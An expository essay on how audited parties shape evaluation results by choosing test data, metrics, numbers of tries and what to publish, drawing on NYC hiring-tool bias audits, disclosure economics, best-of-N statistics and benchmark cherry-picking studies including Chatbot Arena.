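# When the audited party chooses the test distribution

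## The choices inside an evaluation and who makes them

To evaluate an automated system, somebody collects a set of cases, runs the system on them, scores the outputs and reduces the scores to one or two figures. Employers use such figures to argue that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and AI companies use them to show that a new model beats its rivals or is safe to release. Changing the cases or the scoring method can change the figure for the same system. This matters most when the people who choose the cases and scoring method work for the *audited party*, meaning the company or agency whose system is being evaluated, whether or not it also runs the evaluation.

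Much of what researchers know about the problem comes from New York City. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The audit compares how applicants of different sexes and races fare, and the employer posts a summary on its website. The law sets no pass mark. The audit may use *historical data*, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law's enforcer, defines in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) as data collected while an employer or employment agency was using the tool on real candidates. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines any other data used in an audit as *test data*.

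The other main body of evidence concerns leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their own new language models and publish results when they release the models. Some results are scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let a company compare its model with others. Others come from safety tests, for example of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company usually picks the tests, sets the model up for them and writes the report.

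### Why a result belongs to a distribution

The *test distribution* is the population of cases, real or constructed, from which the evaluator draws. It could be last year's applicants to one hospital chain, a stack of résumés that a vendor wrote for the test, or all the physics questions that a benchmark's writers might have come up with. It may not match the *reference population*, which is the people or cases to which a reader wants to apply the result, such as everyone who will apply to that hospital chain next year.

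The mathematics makes the dependence plain. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start from the error that an evaluator can observe. For a model *f*, a dataset *D* of cases *x* with correct answers *y*, and a rule ℓ that scores each mistake, the empirical error is the average over the dataset:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

What the evaluator wants is the expected error, the average over endless new cases from the same source. With *P* for the test distribution, this is:

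$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

*P* sits inside the definition. If someone swaps it for another distribution, R(*f*) can change although nobody has touched *f*.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating the first quantity as an estimate of the second. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, so developers must not have trained on the test. The cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. These conditions can be loosened somewhat, but even when they are all fully met, they only support a conclusion about *P*.

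When people read a benchmark score, they often overlook the step from performance on the benchmark's own questions to performance on the wider set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimating the latter adds uncertainty about which questions happened to be included.

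Applying a test result to real use takes further inference. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a chain in which evaluators generalize a result to more cases, read it as a sign of capability, extend it to new tasks and then apply it to another system or site. Each step needs its own evidence, and two sound studies may still not support a combined conclusion. For chatbots, the problem arises early in the chain because nobody has a settled description of what users will type next. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution over possible inputs does not establish that future conversations will follow it.

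The same logic applies in hiring, where a test that compares selection rates can show whether a tool is fair only for a particular pool of applicants, not "in general." Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, observe that a model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. A developer who tests before deployment therefore has to guess who will apply.

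### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The basic measure in a hiring audit takes one line of arithmetic. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, so 0.50 for the men and 0.40 for the women. The *impact ratio* divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that did best:

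$$\text{women's impact ratio}=\frac{40/100}{50/100}=\frac{0.40}{0.50}=0.8$$

The men's ratio is 1 by definition. Some tools score people without selecting anyone. For these tools, New York's auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The *four-fifths rule*, from guidelines that four US agencies issued in 1978, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately screens out one group. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test had an adverse impact was expected to show that the test was valid for the job. Doing so was technical and expensive, so the threshold had consequences. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations say that a ratio below four-fifths will generally count as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above it generally will not (EEOC, 2024). This wording doesn't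 cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths. The women in the example have exactly that ratio, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer of them had advanced.

The same paragraph of the regulations makes exceptions for small numbers and unusual applicant pools, and it allows smaller gaps to count when they are statistically and practically significant. Courts have generally declined to treat the rule as the legal test of discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines, including this rule, had gone to the White House for review.

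A ratio alone doesn't show how much of it is due to chance. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of cases an auditor needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 50% against 40% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 770 applicants, but the example has 200.

Now suppose the tool's output depends only on whether an applicant holds a certain certificate. It advances 60% of applicants with the certificate and 20% of those without it. If 75 of the men and 50 of the women hold the certificate, then 50 men and 40 women advance, as before. The vendor then adds 50 more women to the test data, all of them with the certificate, and 30 of these advance. The women's selection rate is now 70 out of 150, or about 0.47, and their impact ratio is 0.93, even though the tool and the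 women who will apply next month are the same.

Raghavan and Kim warn of this move. They add that matching the dataset to the population by sex and race would not rule it out, because the dataset can still differ from the population in education, work history or anything else the model uses.

### The choice points, in order

Before there is any data, someone decides *which system counts as covered*. In New York, this is largely the employer, and Gerchick and colleagues report that employers have a lot of latitude in judging whether their own tools fall under the law. An AI company has to decide whether to test the model with the filters customers will get, which block some requests, or without them, and the results for one version don't necessarily apply to the other.

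The next choice is *the population*, which an outside auditor does not necessarily control. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), the audited company holds the full dataset and gives the auditor a subset, on which the auditor computes the fairness measure. Sometimes even the full population is unclear. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only people with the right qualifications, and each pool gives different selection rates.

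The *comparison group* is the group, model or baseline against which the evaluator measures a result. For an impact ratio, it is the group with the highest rate, which depends partly on how the auditor divides people into groups. For a benchmark, it is the rival models in the table. For an *uplift trial*, which compares people who use an AI model for a task with people who do not, it is the people without the model, and whether they are novices or experts affects the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state the population, task and setting to which their findings should apply.

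Another choice is *the metric and the cut-off*. Many hiring tools produce a score, and a person decides how high a score is high enough. If two groups' scores are distributed differently, the impact ratio changes with the cut-off. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. An employer who hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, despite a gap of 17 percentage points. It is far from clear that the first employer is more worrying.

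Outsiders rarely see the choice of *how many attempts* to make. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers of hiring tools often test a model for group differences, remove the data attributes that contribute to them, then rebuild and retest until the model passes. This may well produce a better model, but if the developer keeps testing on the same data, it also makes the model less independent of the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka list that independence first among their conditions. A language model's answer to the same question can vary between tries, so the evaluator must decide how many tries to run and how to combine the results. *Best-of-N* means testing N versions, or one version N times, and reporting only the highest score.

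The same heading covers *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training) that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, cautions that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to badly misestimate a model's abilities, most obviously by missing those it does not display under default settings.

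Last, someone decides *what to publish*. *Selective disclosure* means publishing some results and withholding the rest, and it can apply to cases as well as scores. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019) considers a company that publishes a chosen subset of its decisions as proof of fairness. An outsider can compare that subset with little more than what she already knows about the population, such as its spread of ages or zip codes.

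### Relevance, convenience and the result itself

An employer that audits its screening tool only on people who applied for nursing jobs would publish the same table whatever its reason for choosing them. Nursing applicants may be nearly everyone the tool will ever screen, the nursing department may be the only one that recorded applicants' sex and race, or the employer may have calculated the impact ratio for six departments and picked the one with the best result.

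The nursing records are a sound choice if nurses are the relevant population, and convenience is also a legitimate reason for a choice. The government evaluators' guidance allows evaluators to consider cost when deciding how many items and trials to run. Singh and colleagues accept that auditors often cannot sample the population they care about, and ask only that they state their conclusions in terms of the population they did sample. Making a choice because of the result it gives is different in kind. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) classes picking a group after looking at the data as a form of p-hacking, which means running many statistical comparisons and reporting the one that worked. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for selecting data or models with more desirable metrics.

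Most evidence in this field does not allow a reader to tell whether someone chose a dataset for convenience or for the result it gave. Raghavan and Kim say that in hiring, firms have so much discretion over the dataset that it is difficult to know whether they used it in good faith. A published audit normally includes the dataset somebody chose but doesn't mention the ones they rejected. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue for documenting the choices and the reasons for them, which would help, although a company can write down a respectable reason afterwards. A plan that the company fixed before seeing any results would be better evidence. Without one, a reader can look at many evaluations together. Convenience might push results either way, whereas choosing by result pushes them towards what the audited party wants, so results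 that consistently favour audited parties are some evidence of choosing by result. This evidence is fairly weak, since companies with good systems would also report good results.

### Which way the audited party wants the number to move

A company wants a high score on a capability benchmark, because customers and investors use these scores to compare models. It wants a low score on a test for bias or danger, meaning little disparity between groups or little ability to do harm. More attempts and more careful elicitation raise a benchmark score, but they can also reveal dangerous capabilities, so a model will tend to look safer than it is if the company puts less effort into testing for them. Similarly, in hiring, Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm may prefer a small dataset when a test depends on statistical significance, because a real disparity is then less likely to show up as significant.

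Some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are both something a company can sell and something a safety test looks for. Audited parties also have some incentives to avoid flattering results. A company that underestimates how dangerous its model is may have to answer for what the model later does, and an employer can be sued over its actual hiring decisions whatever its audit found.

Critics have incentives too. In an example from *Fairness Hacking*, Alice and Bob examine the same data on a credit-scoring algorithm, and each can pick a group that supports the claim that the algorithm is biased against them.

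## What economic and statistical theory predicts

A reader who knows that the audited party picked the cases can discount the result. Economists have studied since about 1980 how well this discounting protects readers. Under some strict conditions it protects them completely, and the audited party gains nothing by choosing what to show. The ways these conditions fail correspond closely to the choices described above.

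### Why silence can reveal a bad result

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a man who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. He may write something vague on the label or leave it blank, but he can't lie. Suppose he writes "at least six apples". A buyer reasons that a seller with seven would have written "at least seven", because that label would have fetched a higher price, so the box must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. The seller can foresee this, so he states the true number.

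The process is easier to follow with many sellers. In Smith's lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each decides whether to reveal their own.

1. At first, only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students average 2.9, so an outsider assumes 2.9 for anyone who is silent.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now lose by staying silent, so they reveal their grades too.
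3. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 speaks up.
4. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves a result that economists call unravelling. In its model, a salesman holds N pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer's beliefs are right on average. The buyer never underrates a product, because the salesman would then disclose his data to correct the belief. Since the buyer never underrates a product and is right on average, he can't overrate one either.

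Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only k of the N results, roughly like someone reading a product launch announcement. The salesman then reports the k most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one shown. An employer who knew that a vendor had computed impact ratios for six departments, but saw only one, could likewise assume that the other five were no better.

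### When readers do not know which tests exist

In the full-disclosure version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can check both the individual facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making *N* uncertain, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would not hurt the business. One of his answers, now the standard account of why unravelling fails, is that with some probability *p* the manager has no information and cannot prove that he has none.

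Apply this to a test scored from 0 to 100. Companies that ran the test publish scores above some threshold *T* and hide scores below it. A silent company may have a bad score or no score, so readers take a weighted average of the two possibilities:

$$E[x\mid \text{silence}]=\frac{p\,\mu+(1-p)F(T)\,E[x\mid x<T]}{p+(1-p)F(T)}$$

Here μ is the average score of all companies and *F*(*T*) is the share that score below *T*. In equilibrium, the average score of companies that don't publish equals *T*, because a company scoring exactly *T* must be indifferent between publishing and hiding.

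If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all companies never ran the test, the threshold *T* is about 41. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no score, 29 publish and 21 hide a score below 41. Readers assume a score of 41 for every silent company. The companies that hide a result have a true average of about 21, so they gain 20 points, while the untested companies, whose average is 50, lose 9. Readers are still right on average, but they can't tell which silent companies are hiding a score, and the results they don't see are the worst ones. The threshold falls to 24 when one company in ten is untested, and it is still 9 when only one in a hundred is.

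In *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), a client pays to have a test run, sees the score and then decides whether to pay again for the right to disclose it. An audit commissioned by the audited party can have the same structure. The market cannot distinguish a client who withheld a score from one who never took the test. New York's posting requirement reduces this ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. A job applicant who finds no posted audit can't tell whether the employer uses no automated hiring tool, considers its tool exempt, or dropped the tool after seeing a poor impact ratio.

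Unravelling can also stop when publication has a drawback, even if everyone knows that a result exists. If the drawback is equivalent to losing 10 points in the example above, companies that score below 20 stay silent. For an AI company, the drawback might be that the details of a weapons-related test would help someone build the weapon. This is an innocent reason for silence, but companies with bad results can use it as an excuse.

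Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe one way withholding can be discovered. After investors learn bad news from another source, management releases information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, which means management already had the information.

### Truthful reports from a chosen test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) finds that the party who designs a test can gain even when they cannot hide the results. In its example, a prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of an investigation but decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to conduct and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as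 innocence.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating report, she calculates

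$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{incriminating report})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent, and every report she reads is true.

The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases. A rational judge's beliefs about guilt after the investigation must average out to the 30% she started with, so she can consider guilt at least 50% likely in at most 0.3/0.5 of cases. If she required 90% certainty to convict, the maximum would be 33%. The investigation also does not make her verdicts more accurate. Out of 100 defendants, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, but she would also have been right 70 times by acquitting everybody.

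Suppose a regulator thinks that 30% of hiring tools are fair and accepts any tool that is at least as likely to be fair as unfair. A vendor might design a dataset on which every fair tool passes and so do three in seven unfair ones, perhaps because it contains few of the applicants whom unfair tools tend to reject. The regulator would then accept 60% of tools, and half of those would be unfair. The vendor benefits because the regulator uses a cut-off. If her response rose in proportion to her confidence that a tool was fair, the effects of good and bad reports would cancel out on average. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but a reader who applies the four-fifths rule to the published table is using one.

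Real audits are likely to differ from the model in two ways, and may be worse for the reader. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor knows no more about the defendant than the judge does. Vendors usually know something about their own tools, so a suspicious reader could treat the choice of a lenient test as evidence against the tool. The model also allows only one investigation. If the prosecutor could secretly run a second, independent one and report whichever looked worse for the defendant, he would incriminate 47 innocent people instead of 30, and only 39% of the defendants he incriminated would be guilty. A judge who knew about the second investigation would acquit them all, while one who didn't would convict 77% of defendants.

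*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who choose a costly test and then decide whether to disclose the result. The model predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate such a market, and that a social planner could make the market more informative and reduce wasted spending on tests by raising the standard for certification.

### When selected data tell more than random data

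Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that a reader can learn either more or less from selected data than from the same amount of random data. They compare an evaluator who sees *n* random results with one who sees the *n* highest of *k* results and knows *k*. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, an examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on whichever they prefer.

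Selection pushes every result upwards, but an evaluator who knows *k* can subtract the expected push. What matters is whether the selected results cluster more tightly around their new average than random results did around the old one. For a single reported result, the answer depends on the upper tail of the noise:

- With normal noise, very high draws are rare and the best of several tends to land in a narrow band. The best of ten has a standard deviation of only about 0.59 times that of a single draw, so the selected result tells the evaluator more.
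- With exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, the standard deviation of the best of ten is about 1.24 times that of a single draw. The selected result tells her less.
- The Gumbel distribution lies exactly between them. Selection moves the results up by a constant and leaves their spread alone, so the evaluator learns the same amount.

A reader's error rates can depend heavily on whether she knows *k*, the number of tests from which a company reports the best result. Suppose, for example, that bad models have a true score of 40, good models have a true score of 60, and the two are equally common. Each test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. If companies report a single test and the reader accepts any model scoring above 50, she wrongly accepts 16% of bad models and wrongly rejects 16% of good ones. If companies instead report the best of ten independent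 tests and she knows this, she can raise her cut-off to 65, which means she accepts about 6% of bad models and rejects about 2.5% of good ones. If she doesn't know this and keeps her cut-off at 50, she accepts 82% of bad models.

Di Tillio and colleagues consider this uncertainty an important caveat. With Gumbel noise, any doubt about *k* makes the evaluator strictly worse off than random data would, though with normal noise she can tolerate some doubt. An earlier version of the paper (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen 2018) considers an evaluator who thinks she is equally likely to be seeing a single draw or the better of two. She often still does better than with random data, unless she was already strongly inclined to accept. The 2018 version also finds that an evaluator inclined to reject can gain even from selection she doesn't suspect, because it corrects some of her wrongful rejections.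 But as the number of hidden attempts grows, an unsuspecting evaluator ends up accepting everything.

The effect on the evaluator also depends on how the company selects results. It might truncate them, dropping every result below a fixed floor and showing one of the rest. With normal noise, truncation harms the evaluator, whereas reporting the maximum helps her. The best of ten results still rises and falls with the system's quality, but truncation puts the reported results of good and bad systems above the same floor, where they are harder to tell apart.

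Letting the audited company choose which result to report can be reasonable when tests are cheap to run but expensive to read. An evaluator may then learn more from one result, chosen by the company from as many tests as it likes, than from a random sample she pays for herself. But she has to be able to work out how many tests the company will run. She also learns less from the best of ten results than from all ten, if reading them costs her nothing. The company itself may not benefit. If the evaluator correctly expects heavy selection, the company has to select to avoid being underrated. With Gumbel noise, it gains nothing from the money it spends on extra tests.

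### How much the best of N overstates

An unsuspecting reader takes the best of N scores at face value, and the size of her mistake follows from elementary probability. Let each score be the same true value plus an independent error, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one score is below *x*. The highest of N scores is below *x* only if all N are, which has probability *F*(*x*)^N. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which also covers companies' private testing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, uses this to derive the gap between the expected maximum and the expected single score:

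$$E[\max]-E[\text{single score}]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^N\right)dx$$

*F* is a probability, so raising it to a power cannot increase it. The gap is therefore positive whenever the scores vary and N is at least 2.

For normal errors with standard error σ, the gap is σ times *m*_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. With two draws, *m* can be found by hand, because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the two draws is zero in expectation, and the expected distance is 2/√π, so *m*₂ = 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger N, *m*_N has to be computed numerically.

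| Versions or tries | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points | Gain if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |

If a model answers half the questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 10 percentage points on a 25-question test and 1 point on a 2,500-question test, so a longer test limits the bias more than a modest cut in the number of tries. The first few extra tries matter most, since going from one to ten adds 15 points in the third column and going from ten to 27 adds only 5.

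The same arithmetic applies to hiring. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the standard error of the women's impact ratio is about 0.13. If the true ratio is 0.8, a vendor that drew two such datasets and reported the better one would report a ratio of about 0.87 on average.

Usually the versions are not identical, and then picking the winner is partly justified. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the corrected formula. If λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality and *V* is the variance of the error, the winner's score is too high by

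$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\;m_N$$

With ten versions, a standard error of 10 and λ = 0.5, the winner scores about 22 points above the average version. Half of this lead is real, and the other half, about 11 points, is luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for models tested on shared data, where the bias builds up while the models are still close and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

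*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this bias inflates the top score even when each model on a leaderboard takes a test of unseen tasks only once, because sorting by score rewards luck as well as ability. An inflated top score is therefore poor evidence of private retesting.

Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. Suppose a company runs ten and reports the four on which its model did best relative to a rival. If the leads are independent and normally distributed, the top four lie on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.38 standard deviations above the mean. Two models that are equal on average across all ten benchmarks will therefore appear to differ by about 0.89 standard deviations, the average of those four figures. Each reported result may be accurate, and more careful measurement would not necessarily remove the gap, because part of the variation between benchmarks reflects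 real differences in what the models are good at.

A reader who knew there were ten benchmarks could subtract the 0.9. Without knowing the total, she faces Dye's problem again, because four reported results might also be the best of five, in which case she should subtract 0.3, or all the company ran, in which case she should subtract nothing.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested a model of this kind in the laboratory. Participants acting as researchers could manipulate which sample an evaluator saw, and they did so largely as the theory predicts, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, whereas the theory predicts that this ability sometimes hurts them because evaluators become suspicious. This is one experiment on an artificial task, but it suggests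 that real readers don't discount selected evidence enough. Applicants who read a hiring audit on an employer's website are probably further from the rational ideal than specialists who examine a model release, although benchmark scores also reach many non-specialists.

The assumption that incentives are known holds fairly well for hiring audits and for most capability benchmarks. It holds less well for abilities that a company both sells and tests for danger. Readers also may not know who funded a test. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the parties agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released o3, a model it advertised partly on its FrontierMath score.

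Besides knowing the incentive, the reader needs to know how many tests there were, which a published hiring audit doesn't normally reveal. For a released model, outsiders can fill some of the gaps by running public benchmarks themselves, so Grossman's argument partly applies again. But they can't test versions that the company never released, and they often can't run safety tests on a model without its filters.

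**Repeated dealings.** Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again, to make the case for hiding as strong as possible. A seller who expects to come back has more reason to be candid, and Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, which the simple models cannot explain. Reputation and the threat of litigation are two likely reasons. AI companies repeatedly release models to much the same readers, so reputation ought to restrain them more than it restrains an employer whose applicants may read only one audit in their lives. It did not prevent the controversy over Meta's Llama 4 models in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as stating that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Reputation restrains a company only if people can find out what it did, and in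 this case they found out from an insider.

The figures in the table assume that the errors in each try are independent. When versions of one model answer the same questions, their errors are correlated, because questions that happen to suit one version tend to suit the others. The shared part of the error shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which version wins, and it is as likely to lower the published score as to raise it. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best-of-N gain is therefore multiplied by √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten gains about 8 points instead of 15. In hiring, the correlation depends on how the datasets differ. Datasets from two departments with separate applicants are close to independent, but two overlapping twelve-month windows from the same department share most of their cases, so a vendor gains much less by choosing between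 them.

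## Experiments that vary only the datasets or the number of tries

The more tests disagree with one another, the more a company can gain by picking its own. Researchers can measure this without knowing anyone's motives. They run a fixed set of systems on many datasets, rank the systems on all of them, and work out what a reader would have concluded from only some of the results.

### Four forecasting datasets out of thirteen

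Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, did this for software that predicts the next values in a series, such as retail sales or road traffic. They ran thirteen methods, seven of them classical statistical techniques and six of them neural networks, on thirteen datasets that forecasting papers often use. Their error measure, SMAPE, expresses each miss as a percentage of the average size of the forecast *f* and the actual value *a*, and then averages these percentages:

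$$\text{SMAPE}=\frac{200\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|a_t-f_t|}{|a_t|+|f_t|}$$

They first ranked the methods on the whole collection. Then they took every possible subset of a given size and ranked the methods on that subset alone. There are 286 ways to choose three datasets from thirteen, 715 ways to choose four and 1,716 ways to choose six. Finally, they looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest. A method could be presented as the winner if it came first on at least one subset.

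If the datasets agreed perfectly, only one of the thirteen methods (8%) could come first. With three datasets selected to favor a method, seven could come first (54%) and twelve could reach the top three (92%). With four datasets, six methods could come first (46%) and ten could reach the top three (77%). Adding datasets helps slowly, since ten methods could still reach the top three with six datasets. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming a wrong winner by about 40%, which would fit a fall from seven possible winners to four.

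Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use between three and six datasets. Researchers have reported many of these thirteen methods as best in class, and for several of the methods they could have done so with accurate figures.

Selective reporting could change the rankings of the neural networks the most. Two of them, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a careful choice could put TCN first on as many as six datasets. ETS, a classical method, shared the best median rank and its rank varied much less, though it came twelfth on one dataset.

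The percentages describe what a determined search could achieve. A method counts if just one of the 715 subsets favours it, and Roque and colleagues do not report how many subsets favour each method. Someone who picked four datasets for convenience would wrongly rank a method first less often than 46% might suggest.

### A method that deletes a quarter of the data

An older demonstration, by Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, used a method that nobody would defend. They maintain a collection of labelled time series, such as heartbeat recordings, on which researchers test programs that sort series into classes. The usual baseline gives a new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. Their paper includes a page from an imaginary paper announcing a new way to measure similarity, called FQT. In that page's table, FQT beat the baseline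 on all 20 datasets, with error rates between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points lower.

First Quarter Truncation (FQT) removes the first 25% of every series and then applies the baseline. It won on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive and lost or drew on the other 66, counting only improvements of at least one percentage point as wins. On a dataset of medical images, its error rate was 23 points higher than the baseline's. The 20 datasets in the imaginary paper were the 19 wins plus one dataset where the gain was too small to count.

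Every figure on the imaginary page was real and reproducible. Dau and colleagues accept some reasons for testing on only a subset of the datasets. For example, another group picked 17 datasets because they were small and its algorithm was slow, and said so in its paper.

The archive's maintainers had already tried to stop the practice. From about 2006 to 2011, they gave access to researchers who informally pledged to test on every dataset. Some then tested on only a few, and Dau and colleagues suspect they may have avoided citing the archive so as not to draw attention to the broken pledge.

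### Choosing a split or a population for its fairness figure

Developers can select for a small gap between groups as easily as for a low error rate. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) shows how discrimination-hacking, whether deliberate or accidental, can produce fairness figures that do not hold beyond one sample.

Their main experiment used mortgage records from Boston and software meant to equalize the rates at which a model selects men and women. They randomly split the records into training and test sets ten times, each time training four common types of model and measuring the gap in selection rates on the test set.

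| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits (percentage points) | Gap on the split that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was about twice as unequal as the others on average, yet on one split it looked like the fairest of the four. On a German credit dataset, its average gap was 9.2 points and its smallest was 0.8. The other models averaged between 8.1 and 8.9, so logistic regression was only slightly less fair than they were. But publishing only the 0.8 would have understated its typical gap by a factor of more than ten.

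Each new split changed both the training data and the test data, so this experiment does not separate the effect of choosing a model from the effect of choosing a test. Black and colleagues separated the two by training models on one part of Boston and testing the same models on another. The gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6 for logistic regression and from 1.0 to 5.9 for the random forest. They repeated this with census data on incomes. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in the original population, at 3.3 points, but only the third smallest in the new one, at 11.5. All eight gaps grew. Some growth was to be expected because the software had tuned the models to the original population, but a vendor who tests on data resembling its training data gets the same advantage.

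Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, also kept the model fixed. Their model used US census data to predict whether people had public health insurance, and their fairness measure compared its error rates across racial groups. They listed the choices an evaluator could plausibly make and computed the measure for every combination. The same model received very different scores even though the fairness metric stayed the same, whereas *Fairness Hacking*, discussed earlier, is largely about switching between metrics.

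### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

The best-documented case of choosing among tries comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model *i* a strength β, defined so that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

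The site finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts each strength β to a more readable score, 1000 + (400/ln 10)β. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their battles, and one with a 17-point lead should win 52%.

The calculation assumes that the battles are an unbiased sample for each model. As the best-of-N derivation above shows, a company breaks this assumption when it enters many versions under false names and publishes only the highest score.

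*The Leaderboard Illusion* collected about 5,900 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had trained it. It found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

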